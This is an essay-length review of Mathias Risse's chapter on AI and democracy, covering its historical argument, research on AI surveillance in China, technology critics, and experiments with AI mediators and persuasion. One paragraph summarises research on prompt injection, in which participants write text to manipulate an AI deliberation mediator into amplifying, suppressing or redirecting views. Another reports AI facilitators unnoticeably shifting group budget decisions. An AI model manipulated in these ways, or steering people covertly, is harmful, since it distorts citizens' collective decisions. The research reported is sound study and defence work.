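# Mathias Risse's "Artificial Intelligence and the Past, Present, and Future of Democracy"

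## The chapter and its historical argument about technology and democracy

"Artificial Intelligence and the Past, Present, and Future of Democracy" is an essay in political philosophy by Mathias Risse, who holds a chair in human rights, global affairs and philosophy at Harvard University and directs its Carr-Ryan Center for Human Rights. He argues that artificial intelligence (AI) can greatly strengthen democracy, but only if people make the necessary design choices and political effort. Risse (2021) first published the essay on 28 July 2021 as a paper of Harvard's Carr Center for Human Rights Policy. It then became chapter 6 of *The Cambridge Handbook of Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which is free to read online. Risse (2023) later reworked it as chapter 3 of his book *Political Theory of the Digital Age*, as part of a wider theory.

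Risse opens the chapter with Langdon Winner, who argued in his 1980 essay "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" against the view that technology is neutral and only its use matters. Winner held that devices and systems can be political in two ways. Some are flexible in design and can help establish different patterns of power. A road network, for example, can take everybody to work, or it can keep some people subordinate by leaving them unable to reach decent jobs. Other technologies have one pattern of power more or less built in. Winner's example is atomic energy, which requires an industrial, scientific and military elite to provide and protect it. Risse places AI in the first category, with road networks.

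That classification matters because if AI resembled atomic energy, better design could not make it democratic, and Risse's practical proposals would have no point. Winner expected less of computers than Risse does. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, in 1984 he contrasted "computer romantics", who hope that each advance will finally deliver on computing's promise for democracy, with sceptics like himself, who think that more powerful technologies serve the powerful first and perhaps only. Winner's pessimism is compatible with classing AI as flexible, since a flexible technology will still serve the powerful if they design it. The classification therefore settles very little about whether AI will end up serving democracy.

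### The devices of democracy in Athens and the United States

Risse observes that political theorists usually treat democracy as an ideal or as a framework of institutions. He wants to study its materiality, meaning the devices, systems and practices, such as ballots, post and media, through which people make democratic decisions. He takes this approach from the social theorist Bruno Latour, who insisted that nothing matters in isolation and that human activities depend on many more people and things than the most visible participants. Latour called such a web of people and things an actor-network. Risse therefore expects AI both to give voters and politicians a new tool and to change them, including how they see themselves and what relationships they have.

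Risse relies on David Stasavage's *The Decline and Rise of Democracy* (2020) for the history. Stasavage, a political scientist at New York University, distinguishes two forms of democracy. In early democracy, a ruler governed together with a council or assembly whose members were independent of him, usually in a small polity. Modern democracy is representative government over a large territory, with competitive elections and broad but occasional participation. Early democracy existed well beyond Greece; Stasavage told the physicist Sean Carroll in a late 2020 podcast interview that it appears in perhaps half of the 186 societies in a standard anthropological sample. John Keane objected in a book review that "ruler", "council" and "governance" fit strangely into the vocabulary of democracy and that Stasavage leaves them undefined. Risse partly concedes this in a footnote, where he says that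 many of Stasavage's cases would not count if democracy needs a common people distinct from an aristocracy. He keeps the category because he needs the contrast with autocracy, and a loose definition does little harm for that purpose.

Athens is the most participatory case and Risse's main example. In the sixth century BC, Cleisthenes divided the city into 139 demes, local units of 150 to 250 men, and grouped them into ten artificial "tribes", each combining demes from different parts of Attica. Each tribe sent 50 men, drawn by lot for one year, to a Council of 500 that ran daily affairs and prepared the sessions of the Assembly of all citizens. This system brought knowledge from the whole eligible population into public decisions, and the steady turnover left nobody well placed to seize power.

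Athenian democracy also required equipment. The kleroterion, or allotment machine, was a stone slab of about two feet by three with a grid of deep, thin slots, and it helped officials select the right number of men from each tribe. Because Athens was too large for everyone to know everyone, officers carried ceramic tokens that fitted a matching piece at a secure location, in case anybody questioned their credentials. A water clock limited the length of speeches. Jurors voted with flat bronze discs, and when the Assembly considered expelling a citizen who had become too prominent, voters carved names into pieces of broken pottery. Democracy also depended on enslaved people, whose work gave citizens time for collective affairs, and women had no political role.

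Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay wrote the 85 *Federalist* papers in 1787 and 1788 to promote the new US constitution. Risse counts nineteen that use the word "information" and a dozen that use "communication". The three men expected members of Congress to carry knowledge of the country to the capital, but the size of the territory made this difficult, and one historian whom Risse cites described the result as a "quarantine" of government from society. Better postal services and changes in the newspaper business eased the problem in the nineteenth century.

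Like Winner's roads, the American ballot shows how a technology's design decides whom it serves, and it does so more clearly than anything in Athens. Early American voters used pebbles, peas, beans or bullets, and later brought their own paper, on which they had to spell names and offices correctly. Party leaders then began to print ballots, often in newspapers, with symbols that let people vote without reading. In 1856 the Australian state of Victoria passed a law under which officials printed the ballots and voters marked them in secret. In 1888 Massachusetts became the first US state to adopt this "Australian ballot" by statewide law, and by 1896 most Americans voted this way. Opponents said that honourable people vote in public, but Risse writes that the real trouble was often that politicians could no longer check how the people they had paid voted. The reform curbed vote buying, but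 the new ballot also required literacy, which made voting harder for immigrants, formerly enslaved people and the uneducated poor.

### Why size creates two problems of legitimacy

Risse derives two problems from the scale of modern democracy. The first, the distant-state problem, is that in a large, populous country "state" and "society" easily remain abstractions, and citizens distrust what they experience as remote. The second, the overbearing-executive problem, is that a large country needs a bureaucracy to manage its daily affairs, bureaucracies develop dynamics of their own, and citizens may eventually stop seeing themselves as the ones who govern. If voters elect the head of the executive directly, excessive executive power also becomes personal power.

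Both "fracture points" come from Stasavage, though his opening chapter explains the first, distrust, a little differently. There he says that most people do nothing between elections, and so they disengage and become distrustful. The difference matters for remedies, because better channels of information might cure remoteness, as newspapers partly did, without giving citizens any more to do. Risse thinks that only technology can make individuals matter to politics on this scale, so he does not simply want to keep AI out of democratic life.

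### Why technology has often served autocrats

Stasavage's account of how early democracy arose and declined starts with a ruler who wants revenue but does not know how much people produce. Guessing too low loses income, and guessing too high risks revolt or flight. Council members know what people produce, so the ruler shares power with them in order to tax at all. Early democracy is also helped by a scale small enough for people to attend the meetings, a ruler's need for soldiers, and subjects' ability to move away.

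Autocracy becomes workable once the ruler can get the information without the council. Writing lets officials communicate across distance and keep records. Geometry lets them survey fields, and knowledge of soils lets them set a different tax rate for each grade of land. Intensive farming makes harvests easier for an outsider to assess. A bureaucracy that the ruler picks and controls can then replace the council, and the ruler no longer needs consent. Stasavage calls it a paradox that the advance of civilisation "made autocracy function more effectively".

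The outcome depends on whether a strong bureaucracy or representative assemblies come first. In the interview with Carroll, he compared two commercial booms of the Middle Ages. Song China already had a bureaucracy that could tax the new wealth, so the boom strengthened the imperial state. European rulers had almost no officials, so they had to bargain with rich towns for money, and the towns sent representatives to assemblies. Europeans built strong bureaucracies only later, when representatives could share control of them.

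Risse also cites the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who raised a similar worry for a different reason in a 2018 essay in *The Atlantic*. In Risse's account, Harari argues that democracies outperformed dictatorships in the late twentieth century because they processed information better. The technology of the time made it inefficient to concentrate information and power in one place, and AI might change that. In Stasavage's history the ruler stops needing consent, whereas in Harari's forecast central control stops being inefficient, and either could happen without the other.

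Risse concludes that, on both Harari's and Stasavage's accounts, AI erodes the circumstances in which democracy is more viable than its rivals. This is a fair reading of Harari, though slightly firmer than his "might", but it is largely Risse's own extension of Stasavage, whose *The Decline and Rise of Democracy* has no index entry for artificial intelligence. In the interview with Carroll, Stasavage said that an ancient autocrat would have loved a modern state's surveillance capacity and that some governments are moving in that direction, but he declined to treat technology as a single force. He contrasted cuneiform, which took so long to learn that it served a state elite, with alphabets, which made writing available to anyone who could learn a few letters. He proposed asking which technologies reach ordinary people and which mainly reinforce the bureaucracy. That question is much closer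 to Winner's discussion of roads than to a general rule that technology favours autocrats.

A further gap is that Stasavage's mechanism explains the fall of early democracies, which had no bureaucracy. Modern democracies have had tax offices and censuses for generations, so the state's ability to assess its subjects without asking them is not new there. Risse responds by adapting Stasavage's point about the sequence of democracy and bureaucracy to democracy and AI. He argues that new technology is less likely to undermine democracy where it is already entrenched than where autocracy is a viable alternative, and that existing democracies are in no imminent danger. This step is reasonable, but it is an analogy, and the history alone cannot confirm it.

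### Evidence on whether AI favours autocracies

Most of the evidence comes from China. According to MIT News, the economist Martin Beraja and his co-authors found that regions with more unrest later bought more facial-recognition AI for the police and other local authorities. To learn whether the purchases reduced unrest, the team looked at conditions that favour protest, such as good weather. *Autocracy and AI Innovation*, Stanford SCCEI's summary of the research, reports that such conditions produced less additional unrest in places that had already invested in AI for public security. AI that local governments bought for other purposes had no such effect, so the result is less likely to merely reflect richer or more modern administrations.

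*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a paper for an August 2026 conference, separates the effect of cameras from that of facial recognition software. The researchers applied computer vision to 8.2 million street-view images from 577,637 locations to map China's cameras, then linked the map to 136,330 protests and to cities' purchases of facial recognition. Cities with facial recognition had markedly fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. Camera density alone had no reliable effect on a city's total number of protests. Protests fell within 200 metres of the most heavily watched spots, but some seem to have moved 200 to 400 metres away. The researchers' explanation is that the software identifies people in footage, so police can reach organisers before a protest grows. The city-level result is a correlation, but it is hard to explain by calm cities buying more equipment, because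 Beraja found that unrest prompts purchases, which would tend to make the correlation positive.

So far the results fit Stasavage's mechanism, except that the state learns who the organisers are instead of how much the fields yield. But opinions are harder to survey than soil because people can hide them. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, a 2025 conference paper, Eddie Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem". Citizens under repression censor themselves, so what they write carries less information and AI trained on it performs worse. In an experiment with Chinese censorship data, Yang found that AI censorship became less accurate as repression rose, especially in political crises, when a government needs it most. More data did not easily fix the problem, though material from the free world did help.

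In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, the Hong Kong activist and former legislator Nathan Law (2026) writes that AI makes the first scan, but human censors still judge the ambiguous cases because users keep inventing puns, homophones and euphemisms. Law also doubts that AI has made control much cheaper. He cites a Taiwanese institute's estimate that China spent 1,331.7 billion yuan on "stability maintenance" in 2019, against an official military budget of 1,189.9 billion. That estimate doesn't cover later systems, so the question of cost remains open.

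Predicting who is dangerous raises a different difficulty. Any system that does this needs a threshold, as Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) point out in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*. A low threshold flags innocent people and causes resentment, while a high one misses real opponents. Because active dissidents are rare, most of the people flagged are harmless. In their example, ten people in a population of a million are real threats. If the system is right 99 per cent of the time about both threats and harmless people, it will catch about ten threats and wrongly flag about 10,000 others, so roughly one flagged person in a thousand is a real opponent.

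Anastasopoulos and Lian say that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic, and that a perfect police state is "mathematically out of reach". That is too strong, because the arithmetic depends on the error rate. If the system wrongly flagged one harmless person in 100,000, the same scan would yield about ten false alarms, which the police could check in an afternoon. Their better argument is that error rates will not fall that far, because citizens change their behaviour once they know what the system looks for, and local officials manipulate the data to please their superiors. In Henan province in 2022, officials reportedly turned the covid health codes of bank depositors red to stop them travelling to a protest. People learned to distrust the system from episodes like that, and mass protests against covid controls followed later in the year. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept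 that AI helps autocrats identify people already on file, filter predictable content and sort leads for human review.

Their account of Iran illustrates a part of Stasavage's theory that Risse leaves out, which is that rulers conceded political rights partly because they needed people to fight for them. Risse's summary mentions only scale, information and the option to leave. In Iran, AI cameras that enforced the dress code for women did not prevent the enormous protests of January 2026. The regime survived because it had people willing to fire live ammunition, including foreign militias, and the death toll may have exceeded thirty thousand. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, a literature review, von Knebel (2026) notes that most European laws on universal suffrage came around major wars, and argues that automation could make both mass armies and educated workers less necessary to those in power.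 He ranks the automation of labour and rising inequality as the greatest threats to democracy, with automated armies and easier repression as contributing causes. Truex, in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, quotes a related point from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that present autocracies need humans to carry out their orders, and humans often have limits to their cruelty. These forecasts have not yet been tested against data. They still give Risse a stronger way to apply Stasavage's theory to AI than the one he chose, because modern states solved their information problem long ago but still depend on soldiers and workers.

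None of this research measures whether AI helps autocracies more than it helps democracies, which is the issue in Risse's sentence about viability. Evidence that Chinese police use AI to prevent protests doesn't show what a democracy could gain from the same technology. In *How AI Agents Are Empowering Human-Rights Defenders*, published in the *Journal of Democracy*, Alex Gladstein argues that activists can use AI to level the playing field. In the same journal, Yang and Margaret Roberts argued instead that autocracies have the advantage in data, since they can collect valuable material from democracies, while democracies take in data that repression has tainted. The evidence is enough for Risse's more modest conclusion, that technology is indispensable to modern democracy but "not its natural ally", though it does not yet support the claim that AI makes democracy the less viable system.

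His point about sequence has held up better. In *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) note that recorded dissent in China has kept rising as digital control has expanded, although they allow that surveillance may be suppressing other protests. They see a larger danger in countries that are only now sliding towards autocracy. China built its apparatus over decades, on top of neighbourhood committees and local police, whereas a government without such a base can now buy facial recognition and "safe city" systems ready-made. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) also stresses that AI reduces the cost and labour of surveillance, and that its expansion is not limited to historically authoritarian regimes. This is close to what Risse predicted for places where autocracy is a real possibility. Carrozza and colleagues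 made their judgement at the start of a three-year project, and a proper test would have to follow the countries that bought such systems and compare them with similar ones that did not.

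## Four critics of technology and the case against a democracy run by AI

Risse thinks technology can serve democracy if people design it well. Several influential twentieth-century thinkers doubted that good design would be enough, and Risse discusses four of them before making his own proposals. He then also argues against the opposite extreme, an imagined future in which AI runs most of a democracy.

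### What the four critics feared

Lewis Mumford, an American historian and critic, held that people organised themselves as machines long before they built complicated ones. In *The First Megamachine*, he started from an engineer's definition of a machine as a combination of resistant parts, each with a special function, that works under human control to transmit motion and perform work. He argued that the workforce behind the Egyptian pyramids met this definition literally. It had levers and ramps but no pulleys, yet it built the Great Pyramid so exactly that the 755-foot sides of the base differ by only 7.9 inches. This "megamachine" also needed a bureaucracy that passed orders down unchanged and a priesthood that kept its knowledge secret, because nobody would believe the priests were infallible if everyone could check what they knew. Mumford thought that scientists and computers now fill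 the priests' role. Risse warns that AI, and even preparation for general AI (systems that approximate human performance across many domains), could streamline the capacities of most people, which would be bad for any government based on meaningful consent.

The ancient megamachine Mumford describes was also fragile, and fell apart once people stopped believing in the king. A megamachine that replaced soldiers, who may refuse to shoot, with AI would not have that weakness, so Mumford's history is more worrying than Risse's short summary suggests.

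The German philosopher Martin Heidegger was concerned with how technology changes what people see. In "The Question Concerning Technology" (1953) he compared an old wooden bridge on the Rhine with a hydroelectric plant. The bridge leaves the river as a natural environment that people can still look at with wonder, whereas the plant turns it into a supplier of water power. Heidegger used the term *Gestell*, or "enframing", for the modern outlook in which everything, including people, appears only as a resource. In his argument, even a useful power station that nobody misuses leads people to see rivers as power supplies, and eventually they may forget that there was another way to see them. On this view, democracy merely helps to administer the *Gestell*. Risse warns that AI could make human possibilities vanish in the same way, partly because people who rely on technology don't need to develop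 skills and are satisfied without them.

Herbert Marcuse, a German-American philosopher in the Marxist tradition, argued in *One-Dimensional Man* (1964) that the revolution Marx predicted never came because capitalism, technology and entertainment together create false needs. People who recognise themselves in their cars and hi-fi sets lose the power to criticise the society that supplies them. He called the result a "comfortable, smooth, reasonable, democratic unfreedom". Mumford described a similar bargain as a "magnificent bribe" (quoted in The Frailest Thing's *The Magnificent Bribe*, 2018). The system gives everyone a share in its goods, and in return gains a hold that threatens the rest of democracy. Risse adds only that Marcuse would now regret that people see themselves in what AI offers. If Marcuse is right, citizens' contentment is not evidence that their society is free. This matters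 for research on AI and democracy, which often asks people whether they liked the process.

Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist, used "technique" for almost any rational, systematic method, with machines as the clearest case. He accepted that people control particular techniques, such as operating machines or building roads, but argued that each technique creates problems that call for more technique, and that the whole outgrows anyone's control. Ellul thought industry and the military adopted automation simply because it was technically possible, whatever politicians believed they were deciding. Experts tell politicians the possible solutions and their likely consequences, then withdraw. Politicians are then accountable for choices that only the unaccountable experts understand. Risse writes that AI "would perfect this trend".

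### Why Ellul is hard to treat as a warning

Risse notes that grand narratives like these are difficult to establish and philosophers of technology now mostly work on a smaller scale. He therefore reads all four critics as warning how hard it may be to fit AI into a flourishing democracy, and says they do not undermine the attempt. This reading suits Mumford well, because he believed in an alternative. In *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics*, he wrote that two technologies have existed side by side since late Neolithic times, a system-centred one that is immensely powerful but unstable and a people-centred one that is weaker but resourceful. The reading also suits Marcuse, since he never gave up on revolution.

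Ellul, by contrast, argues that in the modern age technology drives everything else in society, so people cannot act on a warning about it. If he is right, Risse's proposals are pointless. Risse doesn't answer him, and Risse's historical examples would not be enough, because Ellul could agree that Massachusetts chose a better ballot in 1888 and still hold that technology as a whole was beyond control.

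An answer to Ellul has to show that politics still decides which techniques a society adopts. Beraja's finding that Chinese regions bought more facial recognition after unrest is a little evidence for this, since a political motive helps to explain who bought it and when. Ellul could reply that everyone will buy it in the end, but no delay or refusal could count against that claim, so it is a poor reason to stop trying. Risse can drop Ellul's determinism and still keep a serious warning, that useful techniques create strong pressure to adopt them and experts gain influence as a result.

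### The Grand Democratic AI Utopia

In the future Risse calls the Grand Democratic AI Utopia, AI largely administers a democracy. The AI has full information about everyone's preferences and views. It gives citizens the information they need to take part competently, and connects them with people who agree with them and people who don't. It consults them on many issues, keeps their views consistent, collects their votes and combines them using more sophisticated methods than simple majority. It also detects fraud and corruption instantly, and flags or removes biased reporting and misleading arguments.

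Elected politicians may remain for some purposes. The AI settles minor matters itself and consults representative groups on others, so that nobody has to spend too much time on politics. It delivers public services with a much smaller bureaucracy, and algorithms replace judges. The AI calls an election when confidence in the government falls below a threshold. This brings the close participation of early democracy to a large country and solves the distant-state and overbearing-executive problems. Some countries let citizens opt out, while others penalise people whose privacy settings keep them out of the system. A defender could give up those penalties and the removal of misleading arguments and still keep most of the utopia, so the case against the utopia has to rest on Risse's more general objections.

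In 2021 Risse wrote that general AI was nowhere near, but that a few breakthroughs might speed up progress enormously, as they since have. As of late 2026, AI systems often complete software tasks on their own that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved famous open problems in mathematics. They remain uneven, but are much closer to Risse's definition of general AI than anything available when he wrote.

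Parts of the utopia now exist as experiments. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) and his co-authors tested whether AI can predict what citizens want. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, volunteers chose between random pairs drawn from 67 policies of the two main candidates. The researchers trained six language models, AI systems that process and write text, on some of these choices and had them predict the rest. The models tended to predict better than simply assuming that people always prefer the policies of the candidate on their own side. That assumption is fairly easy to beat, and the models are a long way from knowing everyone's views, but the result does show that AI can detect preferences that cut across party lines.

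### Whether politics has a most intelligent answer

One of Risse's objections is that the utopia assumes that a whole range of issues have a "most intelligent" solution that people have simply been unable to put into practice. He points out that researchers do not even agree that there is only one kind of intelligence, but a question could have a best answer even if there were several. A stronger reason to doubt the assumption is that citizens disagree about what to aim for. Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) write in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* that there is no established science of which goal to optimise in a society, and that any one-dimensional goal is a gross simplification.

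The objection works against AI judges and AI that settles matters itself, but it is much weaker against AI that only helps people deliberate, since a mediator doesn't need to know the right answer. The best-known test is the "Habermas Machine", which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues built at Google DeepMind and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (*Science*, 2024) reports their experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, mostly in groups of five. Each member privately wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible group statements, a second predicted how each member would rank them, and the system used these predictions to simulate an election. Members then ranked the leading statements themselves and criticised the winner, and the system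 wrote a revised version.

The researchers compared the machine with human mediators, one from each of 75 groups, who had some training and earned a bonus for winning statements. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56 per cent of the time. Agreement within groups, measured as the gap between the shares on each side of an issue, rose by about eight percentage points after deliberation with the machine. In one set of groups, the share that was unanimous rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. Agreement did not change in other groups that only read one another's opinions, so the mediation seems to have caused the increase. But an AI may not be necessary for this, because opinions converged in a similar way in the rounds that human mediators won. This suggests that the machine's main advantage is that it takes seconds and costs little.

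The revised statements gave minorities a weight of 0.36, somewhat more than their average share of the members, which was 29 per cent. Even so, majorities gained supporters more often than minorities did. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) also points out that minorities have this influence only on average, so a particular minority might have none. It looks for voting rules that would guarantee minorities some influence.

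Risse's objection returns here in a smaller form. The machine looks for the statement that will win most support, not the best policy, and somebody has to decide what "most support" means. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe an earlier version that could either weigh everyone's preferences equally or consider only the person who disagreed most. They see the choice of rule as an advantage because it is open to inspection. Volpe's criticism goes deeper. As *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises it, Habermas never said that deliberation should aim at consensus, and a system that optimises for consensus may interfere with people's freedom to reason together. But according to the 2024 paper, a group statement can record disagreement, and people may endorse it as fair without sharing all of it.

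AI mediators can also work without seeking consensus. Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, used an AI interviewer to ask people for about 45 minutes about their lives and their views on policies such as the minimum wage. In a randomised experiment with 181 people, some could then explore a display of other participants' predicted positions, with recordings of the experiences behind them. Those who used the display trusted the process more and thought it more legitimate, although everybody had seen decisions go against their preferences. This matters because democracy depends on losers accepting the result. But the experiment measured how people felt about the process, and those feelings can improve even if the process does not.

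### Citizens as responders to stimuli

Risse also worries that letting algorithms take part in judgements might amount to brainwashing, with "intelligent beings downgraded to responders to stimuli". A second team at Google DeepMind came close to testing this in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026). They had 879 people in groups of three discuss how to divide a real budget of $7,200 among charities. In the larger of two studies, with 675 people, each group held one discussion without AI and two with different styles of AI facilitator. The facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, but people preferred having them, mainly because they felt more included. Neither the transcripts nor the surveys showed more equal participation. The AI also shifted the share going to some charities by up to 5.5 percentage points, and people reported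 more trust in the process in the same conditions where these shifts occurred.

This is close to what Marcuse described, a process that people like and that moves them without their noticing. The shift was small and came from an exploratory analysis, and there was no comparison with a human facilitator, who might also have steered the groups. Still, the finding means that satisfaction surveys cannot show that an AI mediator is harmless.

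Other experiments found that AI can make people contribute more. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) reports that groups with an AI facilitator shared more information but still had trouble combining it. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) had more success in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*. They gave 138 groups of three a hiring task in which each member held different facts, so the group had to pool them to identify the best candidate. The AI summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued for alternatives, without knowing who the best candidate was. All three members chose correctly in 15 of 46 groups without AI (32.6 per cent) and in 52 of 92 groups with it (56.5 per cent). A group with one dissenter counted as wrong, so some of this gain may come from greater unanimity.

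These results are good evidence that AI can support people's reasoning instead of replacing it. However, the hiring task was designed to have a correct answer, which Risse says politics often lacks. The AI's influence on the outcome was much harder to justify in the charity task, which had no correct answer.

### Who could capture the system

Risse also objects that the utopia would require unprecedented state capacities, which somebody could hijack or abuse. This is his strongest objection, and the evidence on autocracies supports it. Yang found that repressive governments lack an honest record of what their citizens think. A democracy that persuaded its citizens to tell an AI their real views would create that record, and an autocrat who took over would have it even if people then stopped being honest.

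Limiting AI to deliberation reduces this danger, because a mediator can work from opinions people write for the occasion, without keeping a file on everyone. But it creates a risk of prompt injection, in which a participant writes text that manipulates the AI instead of merely expressing an opinion. Gudiño-Rosero also studied this risk, using data from a British deliberative experiment to simulate attacks that could amplify some views, suppress others or redirect the consensus. Their success depended on how opinion was divided and on the rhetoric used. He also developed defences, but a system with real power would give attackers far more reason to look for gaps in them.

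### The case for giving AI a larger role

Defenders of a democracy run by AI can point to the limits of democracy today. Most citizens choose between bundles of policies every few years and never deliberate with anyone outside their own circle. Fulay and colleagues note that citizens' assemblies often admit only 100 to 200 people and can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. *Habermolt* (2026) observes that even with AI mediators, participants still have to read, write and come back as a discussion develops, so human attention still limits deliberation. It proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. César Hidalgo, one of Gudiño-Rosero's co-authors, has proposed giving every citizen a personal bot that would negotiate legislation with other citizens' bots.

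The philosophical case for rule by AI is harder to dismiss than Risse's brief treatment suggests. In *The Perfect Politician*, Lechterman imagines an "algocrat", an AI that governs by its own judgement of justice and the common good. Many philosophers defend democracy because it tends to produce better results, such as peace and respect for human rights. Lechterman says that if the algocrat produced even better results, these philosophers would have to regard handing it power as a moral obligation. Others defend democracy because giving some people more power than others treats the rest as inferior. This defence may fail as well, because the algocrat is not a person and has no place in society from which to look down on anyone.

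I would not be so quick to give up the argument from equality.

The algocrat would need people to build and maintain it, and those people would stand above everyone else, much as Mumford's priests did. This brings back Risse's worry about capture.

Lechterman suggests replying that people who do not make their own laws may feel alienated from the society those laws create, even if the laws are good. He admits it is unclear how much this should count against a large reduction in injustice. Risse could have made a similar argument against the utopia, since he says early in the chapter that democracy gives each participant "at least minimal ownership of social endeavors". He doesn't, although it is the only reply that would still work if the AI were wise and nobody could hijack it.

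Public opinion does not settle the matter either. Lechterman cites a 2021 survey by IE University in which 51 per cent of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI, compared with 40 per cent of Americans and 31 per cent of Britons. Yet *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) found an "AI penalty": people were less willing to join a deliberation run with AI than one run by humans, and expected it to be worse. Most of these people had probably never tried deliberating with AI, unlike the participants who preferred the Habermas Machine's statements.

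In the 2023 book, Risse adds an objection closer to the idea of ownership. Citizens who concentrate on building a successful technical system may fail to develop their own capacity to rule together. This applies even to a harmless mediator, because people who always have an AI to find their common ground get less practice at finding it. It applies more strongly to *Habermolt*, where the representatives do the deliberating. But the loss is not inevitable, since AI can also teach. *Agora* (2026) uses AI personas based on real human voices to teach people to find consensus, a skill they could then use in a meeting without AI.

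## Risse's proposals for the public sphere, political power and economic power

Risse wants people to use specialized AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks, to make existing democracies work better, rather than build a democracy run by AI. He discusses the public sphere, political power and economic power in turn, and his remedies become vaguer as he goes. He proposes a kind of institution for the public sphere but says little more about the economy than that civil society and the state "must step up".

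### Public debate after the newspapers

Risse defines a public sphere as the network through which people exchange information and opinions on shared concerns, beyond family and friends. Newspapers were once so central to it that people called the press the "fourth estate". Journalists decided much of what the public heard, and their similar backgrounds gave them agendas. Social media removed these gatekeepers. Risse describes the result with the political theorist Archon Fung's phrase "wide aperture, low deference democracy", meaning that people meet far more ideas and no longer defer to established leaders. But the platforms earn money from attention, so their algorithms promote whatever people click on, including deliberate falsehoods that confirm what users already believe.

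AI has since added to the newspapers' troubles. Zuckerman (2026), in *Civic Information Architecture*, cites a Pew Research Center study of 900 volunteers' browsing, in which only 8 per cent of users who saw an AI search summary then clicked a link. Newspapers produce almost half of original news reporting in the United States, and they lose advertising income when readers stop at the summary. AI summaries could therefore leave fewer people reporting the news, whereas social media mostly changed who distributes it.

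Risse is also concerned about deepfakes, which replace the person in a video with someone else's likeness. The philosopher Regina Rini calls video an "epistemic backstop" because a recording can settle disagreements between witnesses. If anyone can fake a recording, video can no longer do this, and Risse fears that people may stop bothering to separate truth from falsehood.

Elections have so far gone better than many feared. George and Klaus (2026), in *AI and Democracy*, note that some scholars call the fears about AI in the 2024 elections "overblown". They also list serious cases, such as Romania, where a court annulled the first round of a presidential election after a reported Russian operation that used AI and other digital tools. It is hard to know how much AI contributed. In their 2025 survey, which is closer to Risse's point, only 8 per cent of Californians were very confident that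 they could tell real from fake content online. People with so little confidence may come to doubt genuine recordings too, even if few deepfakes fool them.

### AI that argues with voters

In Risse's account, AI chooses which messages people see or fabricates evidence. It can now also argue with voters one at a time. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested how well this persuades people, using three experiments that covered 707 issues and included 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale, talked for about nine minutes with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them, and then rated the statements again.

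In the average condition, people ended up 9.4 points closer to the model's position than a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, and those who disagreed at the start by 26.5. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained.

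Personal information about the participant added less than half a point on average. Models were most persuasive when the researchers told them to give facts and evidence, but they also became less accurate. One version of GPT-4o got 62 per cent of its claims right under this instruction and 78 per cent under others. The false claims do not seem to explain the persuasion, because a model told to make things up was no more persuasive. The number of claims mattered most.

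Risse mentions the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a consulting firm obtained the data of millions of Facebook users for political advertising. But if personal data makes a conversation so little more persuasive, as these results suggest, stricter privacy rules will do little to stop AI persuasion, however useful they are for other purposes. Risse also wants synthetic media to carry a clear indication of how it was made. That would help against a fake video, but users can't tell from a label on a chatbot which of its claims are wrong. In the most persuasive conditions, there were about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and roughly 30 per cent were inaccurate.

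Participants were paid volunteers, and few people may choose to discuss politics with a chatbot at such length. A second project measured actions as well as attitudes. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions, again in a paid survey. Compared with a neutral conversation, this raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other. The conditions that changed the most minds did not produce the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. Campaigners have always tried to mobilise sympathisers, and doing so could reduce the disengagement between elections that Stasavage blames for distrust. The risk to democracy depends heavily on who can afford to hold millions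 of such conversations and whether their opponents can do the same.

### Parks and libraries for the internet

To repair the public sphere, Risse proposes digital public infrastructure, Zuckerman's term for online spaces designed around civic values instead of profit. Risse compares them to parks and libraries. They would inform people, connect them with those they agree and disagree with, and encourage dialogue. He suggests that either many local institutions or publicly funded nonprofit corporations could run them. In *The Case for Digital Public Infrastructure* (2020), Zuckerman proposed paying for them with a 1 per cent levy on advertising that tracks users, which he calculated could raise one to two billion dollars a year.

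Public funding has recently proved insecure in the United States. As Zuckerman recounts, the Corporation for Public Broadcasting had passed money from Congress to public broadcasters since 1967. In July 2025 the Trump administration rescinded more than a billion dollars of funding, and the corporation shut down in January 2026. A government can therefore defund an institution that is supposed to help citizens watch it, which is another form of the overbearing-executive problem. Zuckerman's levy might be safer than a regular grant because the money would not come out of the general budget, but a hostile legislature could still repeal it.

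Local institutions have done better, on a small scale. Front Porch Forum, an email-based network, links neighbours in every town in Vermont. They mostly use it to advertise second-hand sales and find lost pets, but it became an important civic tool during the floods of 2023. Before the 2024 election, the state's public broadcaster used it to collect several hundred comments from each county and shifted its coverage towards the issues people raised. In *Introducing Roundabout*, Witt and Kramer (2025) announced a similar platform that the nonprofit New_ Public is building with five American communities.

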